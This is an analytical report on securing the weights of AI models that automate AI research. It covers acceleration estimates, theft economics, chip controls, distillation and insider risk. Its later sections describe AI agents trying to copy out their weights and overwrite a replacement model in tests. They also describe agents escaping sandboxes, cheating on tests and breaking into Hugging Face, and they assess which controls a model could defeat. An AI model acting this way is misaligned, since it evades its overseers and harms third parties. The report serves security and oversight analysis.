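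The agents' success also varies by type of work. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. A Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that they succeeded 29 per cent of the time at building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. The figures would understate the agents' improvement if researchers now hand over harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned to pick tasks that agents do well.

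People also still come up with most of the ideas. Researchers who refine OpenAI's models after the main training run or work on safety said people came up with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who work on the main training run said they had developed ideas jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Staff generally thought they were still better than AI at choosing what to investigate, though one who agreed was not at all sure this would last.

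The research intern is a goal that OpenAI set for itself, not one of the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, so reaching it does not by itself require stronger security. OpenAI introduced its strongest safeguards because of Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, rates the model as Critical for cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to get that rating, which requires stronger safeguards. To the extent that these safeguards protect the weights from theft, they also protect Astra's research ability, regardless of how OpenAI assesses its capacity for self-improvement.

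### Why the measurements disagree

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

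OpenAI also tracks its models on an internal version of the Epoch index. Since August 2025 they have gained 16.4 points a year, only about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the leading models of all companies since late 2024.

| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Productivity that Anthropic's staff report with the best internal model | about 12x |
| Rise in Anthropic's index since October 2025, compared with its earlier rate | 1.9x |
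| METR's estimate with other companies' models included | 1.4x |
| Productivity implied by what OpenAI's staff would trade for agents | about 1.7x |
| Rise in OpenAI's index, compared with Epoch's estimate for the field | about 1.2x |

Some of these figures could be right at the same time, because productivity can rise much faster than progress and the two companies may be moving at different speeds. But the 12-fold figure is probably too high. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and the people who choose to use an internal model heavily are likely to be the ones it helps most. The figure for OpenAI's index is also a weak comparison, because Epoch's estimate covers other companies and a longer period that overlaps with OpenAI's.

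The choice of measure is particularly important for Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold, which no longer includes a number. A 1.9-fold acceleration would presumably count and a 1.2-fold one presumably would not. METR's central estimate for Anthropic falls just short of the doubling that Google DeepMind once gave as an example. None of these figures measures the pace of Google DeepMind's own research, which is what its policy covers. The company's release of three more Gemini 4 models in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), isn't evidence of faster research either.

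### Recognising a threshold too late

Google DeepMind sensibly uses its own research progress as evidence of what a model can do. Its researchers want the model to speed up their work, so they have every reason to get the most out of it, whereas a test shows only how the model does on that test.

A thief can use a model's abilities from the day of the theft, but a developer can't tell whether the model has sped up its own research until it has used the model for some time. Suppose a laboratory's models normally gain 14 points a year on an index, and individual models land up to 3 points (an invented figure) above or below the trend. If a new model doubles the pace of research, the laboratory will be only 2.3 points above its old trend after two months, which could easily be chance. After six months it will be 7 points above and the change will be fairly clear, but the weights will have been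 worth stealing for all of that time.

The delay at Anthropic may have been almost as long. METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, but did not publish that view until 5 November, 113 days later. Anthropic had assessed the same models in August and concluded that they had not crossed it. If METR is right, Model 2 was past the threshold for nearly four months with security that was not meant to stop a state. Outsiders know of this possibility only because Anthropic gave METR unusual access.

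Recognizing the threshold late would also upset Anthropic's plans. The company intends to finish the security research and AI monitoring promised in its policy by the time its models reach the threshold, so it needs to know well in advance when that will happen. In August, thezvi thought the company was not close to finishing all of this work.

Hacking ability is easier to test. A developer can have a model attack well-protected test systems and see within days or weeks whether it breaks in. OpenAI announced that Astra might reach its Critical threshold for hacking, gathered more evidence, and confirmed the following month that it did. There is no similarly quick test for whether a model will double the pace of a whole company's research.

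### Whether early warnings can solve this

One remedy is to test models on research tasks before they have had time to affect the pace of progress. Anthropic had such tests, and by February 2026 Opus 4.6 had nearly reached the maximum score on the first suite and passed the rule-out score on the second. A cautious developer might have treated this warning as enough reason to prepare stronger security. Anthropic instead decided, based on the survey and other evidence, that the model was still far from automating its research.

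That decision was probably correct, and METR agreed. Models tend to do better on short, well-specified tasks than on real research, so a developer that raised security every time a model did well on a test would often do so too early. A false alarm slows research somewhat, while a missed warning could lead to a stolen model. If a theft would be as harmful as Google DeepMind fears, developers should accept quite a few false alarms. But once every new model passes a test, it is no longer useful as a warning, and developers need a harder one. Current models still score below the maximum on CoBench, though perhaps not for very long.

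Anthropic's other answer is to set the threshold low. It describes a doubling of progress as a potential early warning of the danger, which is a year in which effective compute grows by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion. If an ordinary year brings ninefold growth, as in Anthropic's illustration, that would be about three to ten years' progress in one. Recognising a doubling a few months late would then matter less, because growth that fast would still be some way off.

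This works only if the warning leaves enough time to act. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a laboratory needs two years to reach SL4 and notices the doubling four months late. Its security would be ready 28 months after the doubling. Chan and colleagues think progress could become ten times as fast 18 months after full automation. The laboratory would be ready by that point only if the doubling came at least ten months before full automation. Nobody knows how long that gap will be, but a laboratory that starts on SL4 before it has measured any acceleration doesn't have to rely on a guess about it.

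## What would a thief gain from the weights?

A state that stole an automated AI researcher would have the same model as its victim, but probably fewer chips to run it on and little of the code, data and know-how built up around it. The theft would wipe out the victim's lead almost at once, but it would do less to speed up the thief's later progress, which depends heavily on computing power. A rival can also catch up without stealing the weights, by learning the leader's techniques, training its own model on the answers of the leader's model, or waiting a few months for a free model that is about as good.

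### What the weights leave out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast stolen weights with stolen techniques. Weights give a thief a capability they can use immediately, without further research. A technique is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, who can then apply it to one model after another. The distinction is less clear for a model that does AI research, because its main use is to build more models, which also takes computing power, data and engineers.

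Computing power is the hardest of these to do without. The thief needs chips to run copies of the model, more chips for the copies' experiments, and still more to train a successor.

To run thousands of copies as a research team, the thief also needs software that hands out tasks, gives each copy its tools, passes results between copies and restarts the ones that get stuck. A capable model could write much of this software, but someone would have to test it on a large cluster, and few engineers can keep such a cluster running. Training a successor takes data as well, including practice problems with answers that a computer can check.

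The last item is the victim's own workflow, which includes years of test results and records of failed experiments. Without those records, a thief's agents will repeat some of the failures. Google DeepMind gives the workflow as its reason for recommending no more than SL3 at the acceleration threshold.

No thief is known to have tried any of this, so the table gives rough judgements of how much each need would limit each of three thieves.

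| Need | Rival state with its own AI laboratories | Rival AI company | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The main limit, though it can pool the country's data centres | Small limit for the largest companies | Severe: it can rent or hijack some chips, but not a large data centre |
| Software to run many agents | Small | Small, since it has its own | Moderate |
| Skilled staff | Small | Small | Severe |
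| Data | Moderate | Small | Severe for training a new model, none for using the stolen one |
| The victim's workflow | A delay of weeks or months | A shorter delay, since its own workflow is similar | Hardly matters unless the group does research |

A rival company could make the best use of the weights, but it would also have the most to lose if someone found out about the theft, because it answers to customers, investors and courts. A criminal group would gain little from the model's research ability. It could use the model for hacking or sell the weights to someone with a data centre.

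### How long the gain lasts

Suppose a rival with a tenth of the leading laboratory's research computing power is six months behind, then catches up by stealing the leader's best model. If progress rises with the square root of research input (a λ of 0.5 in the growth model), the rival then progresses at √0.1, or about 32%, of the leader's pace. Over the next six months it makes 1.9 months' progress while the leader makes six, so it ends up about four months behind.

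| Thief's research computing power, compared with the victim's | Pace, compared with the victim's | Months behind after 6 months | Months behind after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.71 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| A tenth | 0.32 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| A hundredth | 0.10 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| A thousandth | 0.03 | 5.8 | 11.6 |

The calculation assumes the thief can use the model from the first day. If a thief with a tenth of the computing power needs two months to get its software working and makes no progress in that time, it will be 4.7 months behind after six months instead of 4.1.

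Whether the theft leaves the rival permanently better off depends on how the rival was keeping up before. If it had always moved at 0.32 of the leader's pace, it would have been about ten months behind by then without the theft, so it is still six months better off. But a rival with few chips may have been keeping a steady six months behind by learning from the leader's products, publications and former employees. In that case the benefit fades, because the gap grows by 0.68 months every month, and after about nine months the rival is back where it would have been without the theft.

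The months in the table are months of progress at the leader's pace. If automated research made the leader ten times as fast, a six-month lead would contain five years of progress at today's pace, and a thief would gain all of it in one theft. This is a good reason to guard a model more closely as research speeds up, even if the thief soon falls behind again.

A rival gains more by stealing repeatedly than by stealing once. If it steals the newest model every six months, it is never more than 4.1 months behind the developer and averages about two months behind. This works only if the developer misses the first theft or fails to fix the weakness that allowed it.

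The theft also takes away time that the leader could have spent on safety. With a six-month lead over a rival that moves at 0.32 of its pace, the leader could stop work for about 19 months before the rival caught up (6 ÷ 0.32). Immediately after the theft, it can't stop at all without falling behind. If it works at half speed to test its models more carefully, it will be only 1.1 months ahead after six months. If it slows to a quarter of its usual speed, the rival will overtake it. These figures overstate the pressure somewhat if the rival gets many of its ideas from the leader, because a pause would then slow the rival too.

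### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast from April 2025, describes a similar theft. An invented American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI systems that can speed up AI research and is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In February 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company in the story, starts using the model.

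*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's supplement on security, assumes that China is about six months behind until the theft. It also assumes that American companies have only SL2 protection through 2025, largely because about 1,000 employees at a leading company can work with the weights. The companies reach roughly SL3 in 2026, which isn't enough to stop China. In the scenario, the American government finds out about the theft within a month and helps OpenBrain reach SL4. OpenBrain also closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so China can't easily steal the next model, a file of about ten terabytes.

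The scenario gives China about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. That share can't be compared directly with the tenth in the worked example, which measures the thief's computing power against that of a single victim company. Dean expects China to merge its AI companies into a single national project around mid-2026. If OpenBrain had 20 per cent of the world's computing power (an invented share) and China's project had all of the country's 12 per cent, the project would have 60 per cent as much as OpenBrain. It would move at 0.77 of OpenBrain's pace and be only 1.4 months behind after six months. A country with far fewer chips could therefore stay close to the leading company if it pooled them, at least for a while.

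The theft succeeds because the scenario's writers decided it would, so the scenario isn't evidence that one will happen. Dean does give some outside support from anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops, who largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. He also expects a theft to intensify the race between the two countries and lead China to guard its own techniques closely, because for the first time it would have something the United States might want.

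### Are chips a better thing to guard?

If computing power limits what a thief can do with stolen weights, governments could restrict chips instead of relying on laboratories to keep the weights safe. The United States has limited exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Such controls reduce the damage from a theft and also slow rivals that never steal anything.

The worked example allows a rough comparison between preventing a theft and imposing export controls. Preventing one theft preserves a lead of six months. Suppose the rival would have half the leader's research computing power without export controls and a tenth with them. The controls then slow the rival from 0.71 to 0.32 of the leader's pace, which preserves 0.39 months of lead every month, or six months of lead after about 15 months. Preventing the theft therefore preserves more lead than the controls only over periods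 shorter than about 15 months. If the most dangerous stage of automated research lasts for a year or less, as some forecasts of an intelligence explosion imply, weight security matters more than this argument suggests.

Chinese companies can also get around export controls by renting chips in data centres abroad over the internet. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such data centres could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. In November, the American government responded by requiring export licences for advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and by restricting large-scale remote access from other countries. If these restrictions cut off the whole quarter and China could not replace it, the square-root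 rule implies that Chinese AI research would slow by only about 13 per cent.

Smuggling is harder to measure. *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Singh also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, claimed DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on chips that the United States bars from export to China. He made the claim in a social media post, so it needs confirmation.

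Even perfect chip controls would not help against a thief that already has chips, such as another large AI company. They would also do little about a stolen model's hacking ability, which a thief can use with a fairly modest number of chips. Chip controls and weight security are more useful together than either is alone, because chip controls limit how much research a thief can do with stolen weights, and weight security means a rival with plenty of chips still has to close the gap itself.

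### Stealing the techniques instead

A rival that can't get the weights might steal the techniques used to make them. Software efficiency roughly triples each year, so six months of new techniques has about the same effect as multiplying computing power by 1.7 (√3). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who stole it before publication could have made every later model more useful, even though the theft would not have given them a model to run.

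The researchers consulted 20 experts and set out five insight security levels (ISLs), which match RAND's five classes of attacker. They counted 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to techniques. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and assumes that the developer already protects its weights properly.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
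| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intrusions on important computers |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with lists of who may enter; no personal devices for AI research; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Routine state operations | Isolated networks; shielded and soundproof rooms; false details planted to trace leaks; strict rules on foreign travel |
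| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | No remote work on protected techniques; living quarters on site; nobody with access to two of the most sensitive compartments |

Working at ISL5 would be more like working on a secret weapons programme than at a technology company. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, which the compartments are meant to prevent. The experts mostly agreed that the top levels would be effective but very costly, and disagreed over whether they were worth it. Experts from ordinary cybersecurity also doubted the value of soundproofing and similar physical measures, while most from intelligence agencies thought them essential.

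Techniques are harder to contain than weights because many are short. Workshop participants said that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Many employees need to know a technique to use it, and outsiders can sometimes infer it from a product's behaviour. Developers can't count on the most valuable techniques being too long or complicated to leak easily. The experts worried most about people, including employees who give something away at a conference or a party. They thought that even amateurs could use social engineering or exploit a careless former employee.

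Dean's test for stolen techniques is whether an attacker can get one kilobyte, about a paragraph of text, out of the ten most useful kilobytes that a company produced in the past month. The weights in his forecast take up two terabytes, which he describes as about a million times more, though his own figures give two billion. He thinks that in 2025 a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to steal something important.

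In the best-known court case, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, in March 2024 with stealing trade secrets while he secretly worked with two Chinese technology companies. They said he had copied text from confidential files into a note-taking application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account over about a year. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, not model weights. Someone with stolen weights would still lack this sort of know-how, so each kind of theft could make the other more useful. In another case, xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he had taken confidential files about its Grok models before leaving to join OpenAI. Disputes like this are hard to separate from ordinary job changes, because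 engineers take what they remember with them even if they copy nothing.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company might reasonably protect its weights to SL4 and its techniques only to ISL2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. That choice has two weaknesses when the model is an automated researcher. A thief with the weights may be able to work out some of the techniques behind them, and could use the model to rediscover others. Leaked techniques also keep rivals close behind, which leaves less of a lead for SL4 to protect.

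### Copying the answers

A rival can also copy a model through its public service by distillation, which means training another model on the stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is controversial.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies that together held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, few enough to look like a busy customer's. The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. They mainly wanted Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using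 software tools, which AI research also needs. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In September, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and said the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said it had significantly cut the time and money the companies needed to train leading models.

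The agencies say that DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, both after that period. DeepSeek had also released R1 in early 2025, though the agencies may have meant later versions of its models. China's commerce ministry denied the allegations, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, and said that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models".

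The evidence that distillation is common is stronger than the evidence that it explains how close Chinese models are to American ones. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, which found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. The article also says that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Anthropic agrees that advanced chips are still needed, and argues that export controls limit both how much a rival can distil and how much it can train.

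A distiller gets only a partial copy of the model and has to keep querying it, unlike a thief who has the weights. The developer can close suspected distillers' accounts, or subtly alter the answers it gives them to make those answers less useful as training data, as the agencies recommend. Outsiders also can't distil a model they can't use. Competitors could not use a public service to distil Anthropic's internal Model 2, for example, or an automated researcher that a developer kept for itself. Keeping a model in-house therefore protects it from distillation, but it also makes the weights a more tempting target, because theft is then one of the few ways to get the model.

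### Waiting for a free copy

Some developers publish their models' weights. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

The true gap could be longer. According to *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares public benchmarks with private ones, the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune their models to public tests, on purpose or by accident. But some private testers may run Chinese models through other companies' servers, which can make the models perform worse, overstating the gap. The gap also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking, but there is no comparable figure for AI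 research.

These figures also compare only publicly available models. If a laboratory uses its best model internally for three months before release, open-weight models that are four months behind its public models are seven months behind its internal ones.

A stolen model is useful only until free models catch up with the thief. If an equally good free model comes out four months after the stolen one, the thief gains four months. The thief could extend that lead by improving the stolen model, but with a tenth of the leader's computing power, it would fall four months behind the leader in just under six months. From then on, it could do as well by downloading the latest free model. If free models lagged by eight months, the theft would stay useful for nearly a year.

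This weakens the case for very strong security at today's pace of research. The $50 billion of harm from a stolen research model in the earlier cost comparison should exclude any harm that people could do a few months later with a free model. A criminal group with no deadline might not bother to steal a model. A state in a close race might still badly want those months. If research were going ten times as fast, four months would bring more than three years of progress at today's pace.

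The lag could also change. It may be short partly because rivals distil leading models and pick up their techniques, so better protection against both would lengthen it and make the weights more valuable to steal. Developers that now publish their weights might stop before they reach a model that can automate research. A company deciding how well to protect such a model would have to predict which models its competitors will be giving away by then.

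## What if the threat is the model itself or someone inside the company?

An automated researcher and the employees who run it already work inside the laboratory's network, so unlike a foreign intelligence service, they don't have to break in before they can steal anything. Google DeepMind allows for this when it argues for SL4, warning of what "an actor (or AI systems)" could do with unrestricted access to such a model.

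AI research is hard to do without wide access to a company's systems. A model that answers customers' questions only has to receive and send text, but one that does AI research has to edit training code, start jobs on the company's clusters and read the results. If it is improving another model, which may be a version of itself, its programs have to load that model's weights. A laboratory could put a narrow interface between the model and the weights, as RAND suggests for staff, but every restriction slows the research the model is meant to speed up.

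The model also does this work before its public release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that researchers often test variants without the guardrails of the released versions. It also reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months.

### Self-exfiltration

Self-exfiltration is when a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. Jan Leike described the danger in a 2023 essay, while he was co-leading OpenAI's work on aligning AI systems far more capable than people. He explained in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that his team planned to train a roughly human-level AI researcher and have it work out how to align such systems. The plan therefore relied on a model doing research inside the company.

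*Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration* reproduces the main passages of an essay in which Leike offers a rule of thumb: developers control a model if it runs on their own servers. If it runs on someone else's, they can only ask the owner to shut it down, and the owner may not answer. Leike thought a misaligned model might leave the developer's servers against the developer's wishes, or someone inside or outside the company might tell a model to leave. A model that can leave won't necessarily try, but the developer is then relying on its alignment.

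Leike also noted that the better the security, the more capable a model must be to get past it, and so the more harm it will do once out. This isn't much of an argument against good security, because weaker security would let out the same models and less capable ones too.

He expected an escaped model to fall behind the laboratories. To keep up, it would need many chips and world-class skill in machine learning, and if it had that skill, its original developer could also use the model to build better ones. He thought it more likely that the model would just earn enough to pay for its own computing, perhaps through crime. An automated researcher would have the skill but lack the chips. Goedecke guesses in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models* that Claude Mythos needs twenty or thirty top-end chips just to run, and expects the owner of such expensive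 hardware to notice an intruder.

Suppose a model escapes to 30 chips while its developer has 100,000 for research (an invented figure). If progress rises with the square root of computing power, as in the earlier examples of theft, the escaped model would progress at about 1.7 per cent of the developer's pace, so in six months it would get about as far as the developer does in three days.

A model could get around the shortage of chips in two ways. It might escape and offer itself to a rival state, as one participant suggested in the discussion under *But have the weights left the server*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The state would then have everything it could have gained by stealing the weights. Alternatively, the model might stay on the developer's own servers, which have plenty of chips. Another participant worried about unauthorised copies running there. If the model can automate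 research, this could be worse than an escape, and security that only stops people from copying the weights out would not prevent it.

### What models have done in tests

The first well-known attempts came in tests of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. Testers left memos for the model to find, in which its supposed developers called it misaligned and planned to replace it. In 2 per cent of cases, according to results quoted in Willison's *OpenAI o1 System Card*, o1 tried to copy out what it took to be its weights and overwrite the new model. The memos were fake, so the test measured whether a model would ever try this, not whether it could succeed.

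There is now better evidence about models' abilities. The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food* describes work by Palisade, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Palisade showed that recent open-weight models can replicate themselves by using known security flaws to break into a series of servers and set up a working copy on each. But anyone can download an open-weight model, so these models didn't have to get their weights out of a guarded store. They also couldn't find new flaws, which Mythos can. A leading model inside a laboratory is a better hacker, but its weights are harder to reach.

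The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for some of the skills that self-exfiltration would require. OpenAI (2026) cites its finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step hacking operations. Self-exfiltration would take more than hacking, because the model would have to reach its weights, move a very large file, find chips to run on and avoid notice afterwards. If it had an 80 per cent chance of success at each step (an invented figure), it would complete all four about 41 per cent of the time. Its chances would be better if it could retry a failed step unnoticed.

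### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it never meant to release. The tests ran in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. On 8 July the agents found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and took passwords, private code and some private data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200. They worked in separate sandboxes but shared their discoveries on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems.

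The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating and for probing its surroundings. The incident is strong evidence that agents can get past the barriers around them when they have a reason to, though not that these models were trying to escape for good. A model could have a reason to copy its own weights, because doing so could be useful for many goals.

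OpenAI took a long time to understand what was happening. Agents in earlier training runs had reached the internet by 26 May, and an internal team saw some of this at the time. An alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but they decided they didn't need to stop the test. After an outage in early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. It rebuilt the software and resumed testing on 7 July. It did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it and eight weeks after the first internet access. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, it expanded that monitoring after studying this incident, so detecting the same breach is a fairly easy test.

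### Whether any weights left OpenAI

OpenAI does not list model weights among the things the agents took, but it never explicitly says in its technical report that they took none. This matters because the agents got into OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a cluster inside OpenAI that supported its test environments, and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

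By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model and its relatives, though on 29 July it found one more version still in light use. It moved the weights to restricted storage and removed copies from their original research locations. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI also promised tighter control over access to weights generally. Copies had therefore been kept in places OpenAI no longer considered safe enough, though this doesn't imply that any had left the company.

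The outside investigation can't settle the matter. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their work did not cover the events of 19 July. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, adds that the investigators had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. One of those agents had taken part in the hack. The investigators don't think it misled them, but they can't confirm that.

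*But have the weights left the server*, written before the technical report, called on OpenAI to show that no copy of the model was running elsewhere. Several people replied that such a copy was very unlikely. They argued that a model's weights normally sit on the machines that generate its answers, while the agent's commands run on other, less protected machines. One of them also expected an agent moving through OpenAI's own network to set off more alarms than one escaping a sandbox.

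Events partly confirmed this. The activity on 19 July triggered an alert the same day, but the agents read the 956 secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert, and about five and a half hours passed before staff began stopping the tests.

Weights therefore probably did not leak. The agents were after test answers, and the largest file OpenAI reports them taking was 731 megabytes, whereas a leading model's weights take up terabytes. OpenAI could make this case much stronger by publishing how much data left the relevant systems during those weeks. The post is right that a company should have to show this after every such escape, however unlikely a leak seems.

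### Which protections work against a model

Google DeepMind says in its framework that securing a model's weights also protects against the model exfiltrating itself. In the same paragraph, it bases its recommendations on RAND's security levels, but it acknowledges in a footnote that RAND's scale is "not specifically designed to address this case". The company uses the scale because it doesn't know of a more useful reference. The footnote may refer to AI research and misalignment risks in general, but the caveat applies to self-exfiltration either way.

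A swarm of agents is hard to place on RAND's scale, which is based on people, money and time. The roughly 1,200 agents in July outnumbered the 1,000 people in RAND's largest class of operation, but many of them duplicated each other's work, and they had no spies, budget or years of preparation. They also started out inside the company, like the insiders in RAND's third class.

| Protection | Against a dishonest employee | Against a model |
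|---|---|---|
| Limit on how fast data can leave | Gives staff time to notice a transfer | Works just as well, because the file is just as large |
| Weights on separate machines, behind a narrow interface | Removes the easy ways to copy them | Works until the model finds a flaw, and many copies can search for one day and night |
| Two approvals for sensitive actions | A thief needs an accomplice | Works if people give the approvals; two copies of one model may share the same fault |
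| Monitoring for unusual behaviour | Compares people with their usual habits | Harder to set up, but the developer can record every action and much of the reasoning |
| Background checks and the threat of prosecution | Screen out some thieves and deter others | No effect; testing the model's alignment is the nearest substitute |

The events of 19 July show why the first row matters. If agents had started copying a two-terabyte model when the alert went off, a limit of one megabyte per second would have let out about 20 gigabytes, or 1 per cent of the file, before staff began stopping the tests. At one gigabyte per second, the agents would have copied the whole model in 33 minutes.

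A developer has some advantages over a model that it doesn't have over an employee. It can switch the model off, search its records for signs of a plan and retrain it. OpenAI now has automated monitors read its models' written reasoning, and aims to alert staff to anything worrying within 30 minutes. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, told Sabin that securing test environments is a "losing battle" on its own, because the agents will be much more capable in six months and will keep looking for holes if their motives stay the same. She may be too pessimistic about data limits, which don't depend on outwitting the model, but most of the other protections in the table weaken as models improve.

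### Employees and executives

An employee can steal the weights or misuse the model without stealing it. Stronger protection against theft does little to prevent misuse, because some employees need to use the model for their work. Some also have access to versions without safeguards. Transformer raises the possibility that an insider could turn a well-behaved model into one that sends its own weights to a foreign government.

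Google DeepMind considers its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, enough to deal with insider misuse of models that reach its thresholds for weapons, hacking and manipulation. It does not make the same judgement about AI research, where its possible safeguards for high-risk internal use include monitoring, audits and limits on what the model can do.

Its confidence about the other thresholds is debatable. Linwei Ding, the engineer convicted of stealing Google's trade secrets, spent a year copying documents, which shows how long a trusted employee can do harm under ordinary controls. He did not misuse a model, but an employee who used one that is good at hacking might do similar harm in an afternoon.

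Anthropic's stricter recommendation for automated research covers even the chief executive. Meeting it would probably require rules on internal use, backed by controls or monitoring that insiders could not easily get around. Developers should also account for internal tools that have fewer restrictions than their products, and for insiders who secretly modify a model.

Automated research makes it more reasonable to guard a company against its own chief executive. Today, an executive who wanted a secret model that obeyed only him would need many engineers to build it, and any of them could refuse or tell someone. With an automated researcher, he might need only enough chips and a plausible explanation for using them.

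### Does tight security give a few people too much power?

The same reasoning also supports an objection to strong security. A laboratory that follows the strictest advice would limit access to the weights to a few dozen people, divide its research into secret compartments and perhaps keep its best model in-house. Those few people, or a government that controlled them, might have sole use of the most powerful technology available. They could use it to take control of a company or even a country, and hardly anyone else would know enough to object. On this view, it might be less dangerous for the model to leak to several rivals than to stay completely secret.

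To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose each employee with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to steal the model and a 5 per cent chance of noticing and reporting serious misuse by an executive.

| | 1,000 people with access | 20 people with access |
|---|---|---|
| At least one would-be thief | 63% | 2% |
| At least one person reports an executive's misuse | almost 100% | 64% |

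Limiting access to 20 people nearly removes the first danger but leaves about a one in three chance that nobody reports the second. The real chance could be higher, since an executive would probably choose them for their loyalty.

Divided access can reduce this conflict. If two people must approve any copying of the weights, a theft from the group of 1,000 requires at least two would-be thieves. The chance that the group contains at least two is 26 per cent, and they would still have to find each other. A laboratory could also let hundreds of employees use the model and see what others do with it, while giving almost nobody the ability to copy the weights. The objection is therefore much stronger against secrecy about how a company uses its models than against protection of the weights. But the highest security levels tend to involve both, because compartments that restrict access to the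 weights also hide how the model is used.

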